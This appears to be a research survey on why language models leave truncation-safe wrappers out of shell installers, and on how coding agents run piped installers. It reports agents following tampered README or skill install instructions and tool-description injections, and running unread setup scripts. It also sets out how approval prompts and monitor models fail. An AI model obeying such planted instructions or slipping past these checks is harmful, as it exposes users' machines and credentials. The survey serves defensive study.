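A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that counts how often models leave out the function wrapper or tests whether they notice the risk of truncation when reviewing a script. Such a study may have been published elsewhere, for example on a blog.

The closest work on shell scripts is *BashCoder-R1* (2026), which describes a model trained to write more robust Bash. In one example, an ordinary code model wrote a script to update PlexConnect, a media program. The prompt asked for "proper structure, error handling, comments, and best practices", but according to the paper the script still had robustness problems serious enough to make it unusable. The example is relevant because an update script does much the same work as an installer, but it is only one script, chosen to show the new model's advantage, and it doesn't involve a partial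 download.

The rest has to be inferred from memory-safety bugs and web applications. Like many of those faults, a missing wrapper is an omission from code that works. Rahman and colleagues describe most of the security faults in their tests as omissions of this kind. Automatic analysers reported the relevant fault in only 15% of insecure programs, and reported a similar fault in 12% of secure ones.

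Asking a model for a second version may not help. Rahman and colleagues had each model write several programs for every task. For 86% of the insecure working programs, all the model's other working programs for that task were insecure too. If the same holds for shell scripts, a model that leaves out the wrapper once will probably leave it out again.

A model's results on web servers or video software can't predict how often it would write an unwrapped installer. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the choice of task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained only 6%.

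Models may do better with installers than with memory bugs. To prevent a memory bug, a model has to work out which value could be wrong and put the right check in the right place. A wrapper is the same few lines in any script, and it doesn't change what the script does when the download succeeds. Well-known installers such as Docker's and Tailscale's include one, with a comment explaining why, so models have probably seen the pattern during training.

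An omission is also more likely because an unwrapped script is sound when the user runs it from a complete file. Unless the request mentions that people will pipe the installer, the model may have no reason to protect against truncation, and a reviewer asked "Does it contain any bugs?" could reasonably answer no. A reminder about security might not help much either, because a dropped connection is an accident rather than an attack. The model could add a checksum or remove an unnecessary `sudo` but leave the script unwrapped.

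The ETH Zurich results suggest that the surrounding code also matters. Developers often add an installer to a project that already has build and test scripts, which run from files on disk and seldom need a wrapper. An agent that follows the style of those scripts could write an installer that matches the project but is unsafe to pipe. None of these studies tested that case. The same tendency might help an agent that has a well-wrapped installer to copy.

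## What generated shell scripts leave out, and why

Shell scripts written by language models usually work but often lack ordinary safeguards. The tests described below show which omissions a test can detect. This may help explain why models leave out the wrapper, though the tests didn't check for it.

### BashBench

*BashCoder-R1* introduces BashBench, a set of 952 tasks for comparing its model with others. A single command is enough for 773 of them. The other 179 need a script of several lines, which is closer to writing an installer.

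Without running the script, `bash -n` looks for syntax errors and ShellCheck reports common mistakes, such as an unquoted variable. A functional test then runs the script in a temporary directory, with imitations of any files and programs it needs, and checks the outcome. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models being compared, wrote these tests, and people reviewed all of them.

The table gives the five measures for the longer scripts. The ShellCheck column gives a share of the scripts with valid syntax, and the other columns give shares of all 179.

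| Model | Valid syntax | ShellCheck finds something | Valid, with no findings | Works | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95.0% | 87.1% | 12.3% | 91.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 97.8% | 66.3% | 33.0% | 92.7% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.8% | 40.0% | 58.7% | 91.1% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.9% | 36.2% | 63.1% | 89.4% | 60.9% |
| BashCoder-R1 | 95.0% | 16.5% | 79.3% | 93.9% | 73.2% |

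About nine in ten scripts from each of these models worked. The models differed mainly in how many mistakes ShellCheck found in their scripts. The other models tested, from the Qwen, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families, passed every check in at most 30.2% of tasks. All of these models are older than the agents in the ETH Zurich study, and newer ones may do better.

Some of the figures need careful reading. In each of two pairs of Qwen models, the two models have four identical scores out of five, which may be a copying error. Qwen3-32B wrote valid syntax in only 25.1% of its longer scripts, yet 36.3% passed their functional tests, so at least 20 scripts must have passed even though `bash -n` rejected them. This is probably because Bash runs everything above a syntax error, so a script can finish its work before it reaches the broken line.

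The PlexConnect script mentioned earlier came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest model in the table. It lacked the error handling and `PATH` configuration that the prompt had asked for. If fetching the update failed, the script would restart the program anyway. It also contained the placeholder `/path/to/plexconnect` instead of the real directory, used an unsuitable command to stop the service, and never checked that the tool for controlling services was available. BashCoder-R1's version starts with `set -euo pipefail` and checks whether the important commands succeeded.

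Functional tests can also reject scripts that work. In *ScriptSmith* (Aggarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B wrote scripts for 153 Bash tasks. The tests accepted 27% of the scripts, while four experts accepted 42%. One script, which had to display the first IP address of google.com, failed because it printed a few words before the address and the test accepted only the address.

The experts and the tests both judged whether a script did what the task described, so a wrapper would not have changed either score. Automatic revision also sometimes made scripts worse. For example, one script correctly listed files accessed within the last hour, but when the researchers asked the model to explain the script's error, it invented an explanation and rewrote the script to list files modified within the last hour.

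### A missing construct is hard to spot

In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models, all now old, on PowerShell, Microsoft's shell and scripting language: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the model, 2% to 46% of the scripts worked, and 0% to 34% passed PSScriptAnalyzer, Microsoft's counterpart to ShellCheck, without a warning or an error.

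Zhang and colleagues loosely call any script that fails this check "insecure". Some of their 28 rules are about style, such as one against plural nouns in command names, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the scripts were dangerous.

Their review results are more relevant to the wrapper. They gave GPT-4o scripts that broke one or more rules and asked it to identify the violations. It flagged 79.3% of the scripts that used `Write-Host`, a discouraged command that a simple text search can find. Another rule requires functions that change the system to let the user preview or confirm the change. GPT-4o detected violations of this rule in only 3% of cases. The figure rose to 47% when the researchers supplied a list of rule names, but only to 21.2% when they supplied the full documentation, perhaps because the longer text interfered with detection.

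A missing wrapper also leaves no suspicious command for a reviewer to notice. A model given a list of things to check may be much better at catching the omission than one given only the script.

GPT-4o repaired 29.5% of faulty scripts when given only the script and 80% when also given PSScriptAnalyzer's report of the faults. This is much like the generation-review gap, except that an outside program found the faults.

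### An unwrapped installer can pass every check

The unwrapped upgrade script from earlier, with `#!/bin/sh` and `set -eu` added at the top, can pass all of BashBench's checks. The syntax is valid, so `bash -n` reports nothing. ShellCheck has no rule that requires a wrapper, and it finds nothing else to report. The script would also pass a functional test that put an archive in `/tmp` and an old version in `/opt/tool`, ran the script and checked that the new version had replaced the old one.

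If everything after the first `mv` is deleted, the script moves the old version aside and leaves nothing at `/opt/tool`, yet `bash -n` and ShellCheck still report no problems. The functional test would fail on the shortened script, but functional tests ordinarily run only the complete file. If the script were wrapped in a function, the same cut would remove the closing brace, and `bash -n` would report a syntax error.

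BashBench's scores therefore don't measure this omission. A model could add a wrapper to every script or to none and get the same results.

ShellCheck also misses many faults that people notice. In *Bash in the Wild*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2022) examined 200 changes that developers had described as fixes to shell scripts and found 182 real bugs. Of these, 122 were errors in the particular program's logic, and 57 came from misusing Bash or its commands. ShellCheck could detect most of the missing quotation marks but few of the wrong command options, and it could not detect missing permissions or check whether a file existed. Their list of common causes does not include scripts that arrived incomplete.

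### How often people use safeguards

Models learn to program partly from public code, so it matters how often that code contains safeguards. Dong and colleagues analysed 1,352,768 Bash scripts from GitHub and another 14,387 from the 1,000 shell projects with the most stars.

| What the script contains | All projects | Popular projects |
|---|---|---|
| `rm`, which deletes files | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| `set`, which changes shell options such as `-e` | 25.5% | 28.8% |
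| `trap`, which can clean up when a script ends | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| `mktemp`, which creates temporary files safely | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| At least one ShellCheck finding, apart from style | 80.9% | 53.5% |

The figure for `set` covers every use of the command, including uses unrelated to errors, so at most a quarter of the scripts in the larger collection use `set -e`.

Dong and colleagues did not count wrappers, but their ranking of language features gives a minimum for the share of scripts without one. `if` appears in 70% of the scripts, and functions and brace groups are both less common, so at least 30% of the scripts have neither a function wrapper nor a brace wrapper. For the popular projects, the same reasoning gives at least 42%. The true shares are probably much higher, because most functions and brace groups hold only part of a script.

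Someone could get an exact count from the database behind the study. Li's thesis on the same data describes tables containing the text of every script and its parse tree, which shows how its commands are nested. In a script with a function wrapper, the top level of the tree holds little more than settings, function definitions and a final call, so a short program could find most of these scripts.

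The count would be weaker evidence about installers, however, because the collection includes only scripts whose first line names Bash. The installers for Docker, Tailscale and rustup all begin with `#!/bin/sh`, so the collection leaves out some of the best-known scripts that have this protection.

### Why models might leave the wrapper out

No published experiment appears to have tested this question, so the five explanations below are inferences from research on other code. Several could be true at once. Anyone with access to a model can test the explanations about the request, nearby code and length, but testing those about training data and rewards requires training a model.

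### Few scripts in the training data have a wrapper

A model will probably write scripts that put their commands at global scope if most of the scripts it learns from do. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the faults in generated PowerShell. PSScriptAnalyzer reported a warning or an error in 47% of the human-written scripts they sampled.

Controlled experiments give this explanation some support. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) compares a model trained on a large set of Python functions with one trained on the same set without the low-quality functions. The second model wrote significantly fewer low-quality functions, and its code worked about as often. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) reports a similar experiment that removed insecure code, but security improved only marginally. Both models in that experiment wrote mostly incorrect code, so it is weak evidence either way.

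How developers prepare the training data may also matter. BashCoder-R1's developers trained it on 676,524 scripts, largely from Dong and colleagues' collection. They removed the comments before training, so the model could not learn from a comment like Tailscale's, which explains why a function surrounds the whole script. They also split the scripts into overlapping pieces of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). In a long installer, the line that opens the function and the line that calls it would fall into different pieces. Other developers may prepare their data differently.

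The main objection is that models don't simply reproduce the average script. ShellCheck reported problems in 80.9% of the human scripts and 87.1% of the valid longer scripts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but in only 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scripts, a lower share than for scripts from popular projects. The comparison is rough because the tasks and possibly the versions of ShellCheck differed. Still, a model that learned from untidy scripts can evidently write tidier ones. A request for an installer should also make well-known wrapped installers more relevant than an ordinary backup script.

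*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and generated code. Of the 101 links it recorded between a fault in the data and a fault in the output, only two concerned robustness. One of the two came from a study in which generated code was at least as robust as human code in 94.2% of cases. That figure includes ties, such as cases where neither the human nor the model protects against a hazard, so it is weaker evidence against this explanation than it may seem.

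To test the role of training data, a researcher could train two copies of a small model on the same scripts, except that a program would first add a wrapper of braces to every installer in one copy's data. If the two models then wrote wrappers equally often, the training data would not be the main cause of their absence.

### The request doesn't say that the script will be piped

If a request says only "write a script that installs my program", leaving out the wrapper may be reasonable, because a script run from a complete file hardly needs one.

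A model trained on public scripts would be more likely to write for this kind of local use. Zhang and colleagues inspected 1,200 PowerShell scripts from GitHub and found only 50 that ran without something from the author's own environment, such as a private module or a particular account. Most of the 1,200 were probably written for their authors' own use. The PlexConnect prompt also described a local script, so a wrapper would have added little.

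However, the word "installer" already suggests that other people will run the script, and a careful programmer would consider how they might download it, or ask. More information in the prompt may not be enough either, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B left out error handling that the prompt explicitly requested. But it is a small model, and a stronger one might use the information better.

A researcher could test this by giving a model two versions of the same request, one of which adds that users will run the script with `curl | bash` but doesn't mention the hazard. If wrappers were common only in responses to that version, the model was probably leaving them out because it didn't know how the script would be run. If they were rare even then, the model had that information but did not act on it.

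### Training rewards what tests and checkers can detect

After a model has learned from existing text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This training doesn't directly encourage safeguards that have no effect on the score.

BashCoder-R1's reward, for example, gives a script 0.3 for valid syntax and 0.5 if ShellCheck reports no issues. The script gets the last 0.2 if the model has written at least three steps of reasoning and put its answer in the required format.

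| Script | Syntax | ShellCheck | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper, no findings | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| No wrapper, no findings | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| No wrapper, no findings, only two steps of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wrapper, one variable without quotation marks | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Adding a wrapper doesn't raise a script's score, but leaving out one pair of quotation marks halves it. For each task, the model writes eight scripts, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two of them score 1.0, training reinforces them equally, even if only one has a wrapper.

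The same reward encourages other safeguards. The most common ShellCheck warning that Dong and colleagues list, found in 21.5% of human scripts, is for a `cd` command with no check for failure. ShellCheck doesn't give this warning if the script contains `set -e`, so adding it can raise the score by 0.5. This is probably one reason BashCoder-R1 learned to start scripts with `set -euo pipefail`.

Reinforcement learning mostly improved what the reward measured. It reduced the share of BashCoder-R1's valid longer scripts that ShellCheck flagged from 51.8% to 16.5%. The reward did not include the functional tests, and the share of scripts that worked rose only from 90.5% to 93.9%.

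A reward also stops distinguishing between answers when they all pass. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases 60% of its reward on functional tests and 40% on Bandit, a program that looks for insecure Python. Bandit found nothing wrong with any program in the pilot evaluation, so every program got the full security score.

Training on an incomplete measure can make code worse. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, basing half the reward on functional tests and half on security. They compared several ways of judging security, including a static analyser, which like ShellCheck reads code without running it, and a model trained to score security. With both of these, the reward kept rising, but the smaller models eventually did worse on hidden tests of function and security.

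The researchers based their own reward on running attacks against each program and observing the results. With this reward, the smaller model passed 49.3% of the hidden tests, compared with 38.8% with the static analyser and 29.5% with the learned score. In a separate check, the widely used analyser CodeQL missed 66.4% of insecure cases. Truncation problems also show up when someone runs part of a script, so a reward based only on reading the complete file could easily miss them.

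A reward that ignores wrappers doesn't discourage them either, so this explanation may account for why training doesn't teach a model to use them, but not for why the model didn't use them before that training. Commercial developers also rarely publish their rewards, and some may already test for faults like this.

A developer could count the wrappers in a model's scripts before and after reinforcement learning to see whether this stage reduces them or leaves them unchanged. The developer could then repeat the training with an added test that runs shortened copies of each script. If wrappers became common, the old reward was part of the reason the scripts lacked them.

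### Models copy nearby code

The ETH Zurich agents wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code contained faulty examples, so an agent might also copy the structure of a project's unwrapped scripts. If one of those scripts has functions but no wrapper, as Genkit's does, the agent might copy the functions and still leave the new installer unprotected.

This can't explain why a model writes an unwrapped installer when it has no other code in its context, as when a chatbot answers a single question. Even within a project, the existing scripts may be too different from an installer to influence it much.

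To measure the effect, a researcher could ask an agent to write the same installer in three copies of a project. The first copy would already contain another program's installer with a wrapper, the second would contain that program's installer without the wrapper, and the third would contain no shell scripts. If the agent left out the wrapper mainly in the second copy, the nearby code would be the cause. Equal rates of omission across all three would rule out copying.

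### People may prefer short, readable scripts

Developers also train models on people's opinions about which of two answers is better. Someone comparing two short scripts might prefer the one that doesn't wrap its commands in a function, because it is easier to follow and the wrapper's purpose isn't obvious. A model trained on many such choices could learn to leave the wrapper out.

There is little evidence for this. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that takes length into account, but mainly to stop the model from deleting code, since an empty program would always count as safe. The reward allows moderate growth because most security fixes add lines. A wrapper adds two or three lines, so a reward like this would be unlikely to discourage it in a script of normal length.

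Length does not seem to explain why people leave out braces around the whole script. Homebrew's installer is very long and still lacks them. A model that writes several lines of comments or progress messages could also add a pair of braces.

Researchers could test people's preferences directly by showing them pairs of installers that differ only in the wrapper and asking them to choose, without mentioning truncation. They could also ask a model for the shortest possible installer and for one of any length. If models leave out wrappers to keep scripts short, wrappers should be more common when length is unrestricted. In the shortest installers, brace wrappers should appear more often than function wrappers because they need no call at the end.

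## When a coding agent runs the installer itself

People who paste a one-liner into a terminal have usually seen the address in it. A coding agent told to "set up this project" finds the install command in the README, the file that introduces a project, and runs it through its shell tool. The command runs with the user's permissions, so it can reach the user's files, passwords and access tokens. In *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, Monperrus (2026) adds that an agent may run dozens of commands in one task without anyone reviewing them, and that anyone who can edit a page the agent reads can put a command there.

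Piping also hides the installer's text from the model, because curl passes the script straight to Bash and the agent gets back only what the commands print. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same problem with scripts bundled with an agent's instructions, where the model can't inspect what a script did before acting on its output. If an installer prints "Installation complete", the model has little other evidence of what the installer did.

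### Install commands in files written for agents

A skill is a package that teaches an agent a new task. It contains an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts and an installer. The software that hosts the agent doesn't run the installer automatically, but the model reads `SKILL.md` whenever it uses the skill.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* covers all 48,682 skills that ClawHub, the largest public registry, held in March 2026. A text search found 202 matches for `curl | bash` under installation headings. The researchers read them all and judged 192 genuine, meaning the command would run if someone followed the instructions. Elsewhere in the files, only 253 of 525 matches were genuine.

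They also searched for other risky install instructions, such as commands that switch off the check that a server is genuine. They estimated that about 40 skills had a risky instruction in an installer, 266 had one in the installation section of `SKILL.md`, and 910 had one anywhere in that file, so a scanner that reads only installers would miss most of these skills.

Most of these are instructions from honest authors, and the 192 matches are few compared with the number of skills. The count doesn't show how many of the scripts at those addresses have a wrapper, or how often agents run the commands, since a command in documentation runs only if the model issues it. Some skills are hostile, though. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security company Snyk documented skills containing instructions for agents to pipe the contents of a remote address into a shell.

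### Bad names and bad sources

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested what agents do when somebody has tampered with the setup instructions. They built small Python projects with working code and put a different trap in each, usually in the README or a configuration file. Without mentioning security, they asked agents to read the project's files, install everything it needed and check that it worked.

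The twelve scenarios ran on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands. A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided the trap or warned about it before installing anything, because a Python package can run code during installation. The table totals the results across the nine combinations for most of the traps.

| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it | Share |
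|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package's name in the README | 268 of 270 | 99% |
| Misspelling in the project's own list of packages | 270 of 270 | 100% |
| Plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 | 80% |
| Company package source that also offers a fake update of a common package | 55 of 90 | 61% |
| Untrusted package source on the internet | 30 of 90 | 33% |
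| Untrusted source tucked away in a list of packages | 25 of 90 | 28% |
| Untrusted source on the user's own machine | 17 of 90 | 19% |
| Old version with a known security hole | 0 of 270 | 0% |

The agents usually recognised a wrong package name but seldom questioned where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that this is because models have seen many security warnings about misspelled names, whereas companies routinely add package sources. None of the scenarios involved piping an installer into a shell. But the address in such a command is also a source, so the results for sources are probably the better guide to how an agent would treat that address.

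In another scenario, the program's error message recommended installing a package the project did not need. The agents refused in all 90 runs. They were much more willing to follow a bad instruction in a README than one in a program's output.

Within these totals, results differed widely between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted source on the user's machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the internet source in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's better result with Opus to its pause before each command, and Copilot CLI's better result with Sonnet to security wording in its built-in prompt. But they changed the whole harness at once, so the experiment shows that the harness matters without showing which part is responsible.

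### What agents find when somebody asks

In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from the untrusted local source in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for "a quick security review of what was just installed", the model identified the problem and recommended removing the package every time. Models show a similar gap when they write insecure code and then spot the flaws on review, but here the harmful code had already run. As in the ETH Zurich reviews, the question hinted at a problem, and the researchers report no tests with harmless packages to measure false alarms.

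They also tried adding a security instruction before the setup began. Three OpenAI models each made five attempts with each version.

| Added instruction | Caught the untrusted source in a list of packages | Caught the version with a security hole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify names and sources, and warn about anything suspicious | 87% | 0% |
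| Flag package sources other than the official one | 93% | 0% |

The last instruction nearly states the answer, so its high score isn't surprising. The zeros in the right-hand column are more informative. Sonnet 4.6's catches rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10 when it was told to check versions for known security holes, so it had the ability but needed an instruction about that specific danger. If the same is true of installers, telling an agent to use only trusted sources won't make it consider a broken download.

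### Running a script without opening it

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. All 300 of their tasks began with a harmless request, and 13 involved projects with malicious code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 10 of those 13 tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 9, where a task counted if any of three attempts caused harm.

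Both models relied on the project's README and ran the setup scripts without first reading them with a command such as `cat setup.sh`. Opus did open suspicious scripts attached to emails, and it recognised them as malicious. It could inspect code, but apparently nothing prompted it to when the script came from a tidy project with a professional README, as most installers do.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones sometimes check more carefully before installing. When Opus 4.8 refused the local source in Bagmar and Saraf's test, it had downloaded the package without installing it, opened it and found code that collected passwords and keys.

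Agents also tend to ignore signatures. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, gave agents copies of six research programs to install. Most copies came with files to check, such as a signature or a signed record of how the software was built, and some had a signature from the wrong signer. The agent opened one of these files before installing in 9 of 1,920 trials, and it never ran a command to verify anything. Requiring approval for each command didn't help. More capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran no verification commands in a further 216 trials. A publisher's signature therefore gives an agent's user little protection unless somebody builds the check into the install command or the harness.

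In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) connected seven AI applications to a tool whose description contained an instruction to download a script and run it. Four of the seven refused: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI. Cursor and Cline ran the script when the user explicitly told them to, unless the address looked suspicious. Langflow tried to download it but reported that it could not run shell scripts.

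The four refusals came from the models, not from a restriction in the applications, so a different model or wording of the request might have produced another result. The researchers tested the applications in November 2025, and all of them have probably changed since. A blanket refusal would also block the official installers of many ordinary programs.

### A broken download is not an attack

These studies tested whether agents would accept hostile or outdated software that arrived complete. None of them interrupted a download. An agent could avoid every trap in them and still pipe an unwrapped installer from the right address into a shell over a connection that fails.

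It isn't clear what an agent would do next. The harness normally returns error messages, so with `-fsSL` the model would receive curl's error about missing data and might infer that the download was incomplete. But the exit status may be zero, and an agent that relies on it would move on to the next step. An agent might also try to repair a half-finished installation with its own commands, which could fix the problem or make it worse. A researcher could test this with a server that stops partway through sending a harmless installer.

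### Checks before a command runs

Some harnesses let users add a hook, a small program that receives each command before the shell does and can block it. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It examines `pip install`, the usual command for installing Python packages, and looks for unfamiliar sources, versions with known security holes, and names that resemble those of popular packages.

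The hook caught the trap in 10 of 11 scenarios. It missed the misleading error message, which every agent had caught, because the recommended package exists. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. The researchers built the hook for these scenarios, so it may do worse on others. It checks only `pip install` commands, so it would let a `curl | bash` line through.

Monperrus published a hook that blocks a coding agent from piping a download into a shell. It uses Semgrep, a program that analyses the structure of code, to find any pipeline that runs from the download programs curl or wget into a shell. In his test it blocked five such commands and allowed two harmless ones. It doesn't block an agent that saves the installer to a file and then runs it. Monperrus considers saving the file first a modest improvement, because the agent or the user can read the script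 before it runs, but not a guarantee of safety.

The improvement is larger against truncation, provided that the agent stops when curl fails. But the rule matches only pipes, so it doesn't cover command substitution, which Homebrew's official command uses.

Asking the user to approve each command is a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a second model blocked 89% of the same commands.

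Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. A piped installer is also harder to judge than an obviously dangerous command, because the request shows the address but not the script. Even an attentive user can't tell whether the script has a wrapper.

The second model has a similar limitation. It judges each action from the conversation and is deliberately not shown the results of earlier commands, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Even if the agent has displayed an installer's text, the second model doesn't see it. It can still block a command because of its form, and *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a summary on a personal website, lists `curl | bash` among the things it blocks by default. For actions that must never run, Anthropic's documentation recommends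 a fixed rule, which applies before the model is consulted and can't be overridden by it.

### Having a model read the installer

A few tools put a model between the download and the shell. One is *Baish*, from TAICO, a Toronto group interested in AI and security. The user pipes the installer into `baish` instead of `bash`. A model scores the script out of ten for harm and complexity and explains what it does. Baish saves a copy and prints the command to run it. Its own installer scored 2 for harm and 8 for complexity.

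*scurl 0.3.3* searches the script for dangerous patterns and for text meant to manipulate a language model, then has a model review the script and leaves the decision to the user. vet-run's program, vet, doesn't use a model. It shows what has changed in a script, runs a linter (a program that looks for common mistakes) and asks for approval. Its developers say the dangers it addresses include partial scripts after a network error.

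TAICO calls Baish a proof of concept and warns that one model may rate a script low risk while another rates it high risk. A model's accuracy can also vary by scripting language. In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), a Llama-based model classified Bash scripts as malicious or harmless with over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 53% on Batch, an older Windows scripting language.

Even a model that judges installers correctly 90% of the time would raise mostly false alarms, because nearly all installers are harmless. If one installer in 1,000 is malicious and the model is equally accurate on both kinds, then among 1,000 installers it would probably catch the malicious one but also flag about 100 harmless ones. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

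A model can judge an installer correctly and still give an incomplete explanation. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) reports that models failed to point out 29.3% of the places where a package ran shell commands and 47.8% of those where code ran during installation. A model that reads only the installer also can't assess a program that the installer downloads later.

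A harm score doesn't show whether the script is complete. If curl fails halfway, Baish receives only the part that arrived, and half of a harmless installer may look as harmless as the whole. A model might detect text that stops in the middle of a line, but a cut between two commands leaves no visible sign. The user or agent should check that curl succeeded before asking for a review, and then run the copy that the model read.

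## Getting a model to include the safeguards and testing the result

A developer who wants a safe installer from a model can state that requirement in the request, ask for a separate review, and then run copies of the script cut off at many different points. Only the last step shows what a partial script does, but the first two take a minute and make a safe script more likely.

### Wording the request

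"Write an install script for my program and make it secure" leaves the model to guess how users will run the script and which dangers matter. A more specific request answers both questions:

```
Write install.sh for this program. Users will run it with
"curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | bash".
If the download stops at any point, the part that arrived
must not change anything on the user's machine.
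```

The last sentence describes a result, which the developer can test. If the developer only asked for functions, the model could write a script like Genkit's, which has functions but no wrapper. The developer shouldn't ask for an error status after every cut, because a shell that receives an empty script exits with zero.

No study appears to compare these two requests, so the evidence comes from tests of security prompts for other code. General reminders helped every agent in the ETH Zurich study but barely changed the results in *Broken by Default*. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that uses misleading variable names to steer agents towards insecure code. One sentence telling the agents to avoid known weaknesses lowered the attack's average success rate from 22.3% to 19.2%, but the rate rose in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and agent.

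Naming the exact weakness in the prompt seems to help a little more than a general security reminder. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet added features to existing projects. With a general reminder, 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, compared with 15.1% when the prompt named the weakness. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still produced weaknesses 23% of the time when the prompt listed the ones to avoid. The researchers picked tasks that models tended to fail, so ordinary requests would probably produce fewer weaknesses.

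A long list of security measures in a prompt can have side effects. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents build web applications from 100 specifications, with and without a paragraph of security requirements such as password hashing and secure session cookies. Scanners reported about a third fewer problems in the applications built with the paragraph, but those applications also declared about twice as many outside packages, and some gained features they didn't need. In 38 pairs of applications, the specifications mentioned no users or accounts, yet 36 of the applications built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. A general security list could likewise add checks to an installer and still not get the model to wrap the code in a function.

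The industry group OpenSSF (2025) recommends short, specific instructions and warns that irrelevant ones can lead to unnecessary or incorrect code. Its own sample instructions are long. They include a request for checksums on external scripts but nothing about interrupted downloads.

Microsoft's *One-Line Installer Patterns*, which a skill directory republishes, teaches agents to write installers for `curl | bash`. It requires `set -euo pipefail`, temporary directories, cleanup and checksums, but never mentions truncated downloads or wrapping the script in a function, so an agent could follow every rule and still write an installer that is unsafe to pipe into a shell. It does recommend reading rustup's installer, and an agent that did so might copy its structure.

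### Which prompts helped in vibe-coded applications

Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving an agent to design and write it. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They then audited 200 of the web applications that were online. AI agents searched for faults and tried to confirm them with harmless attacks, and two researchers checked each remaining case. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one.

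More than half of the vulnerabilities, 658, came from breaking a rule that a program must follow to be secure but that the user's request doesn't state. A missing wrapper is a similar fault, because few users would think to ask for one.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the fault, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. No request revealed the fault. Each configuration ran three times per vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers checked by hand whether the same fault or a similar one had returned.

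| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the fault returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 210 | 25.7% |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 23 of 210 | 11.0% |
| Added a skill with security checks | 25 of 210 | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 48 of 210 | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 50 of 210 | 23.8% |
| Used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 of 210 | 26.2% |
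| Used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 of 210 | 39.5% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 96 of 210 | 45.7% |

Only two of the conditions Deng and colleagues studied clearly improved on the baseline, though they conclude that nearly all of them can help. Asking for well-structured code or a self-review prevented so few faults that the difference could be due to chance.

The detailed instructions nearly doubled the rate. The researchers suggest that the agent followed them more literally and used less of its own judgement. The instructions described how to build the feature but never named the danger, so the result does not show that a request naming the danger would fail. A long request about an installer's directories and progress messages might also do little to make it safer, but a sentence about truncation states the missing requirement.

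The two successful changes did not work equally well on every kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Runs per column | Baseline | "Ready for production" | Security skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an unstated security rule | 66 | 24.2% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Used an insecure shortcut for a demonstration | 42 | 31.0% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
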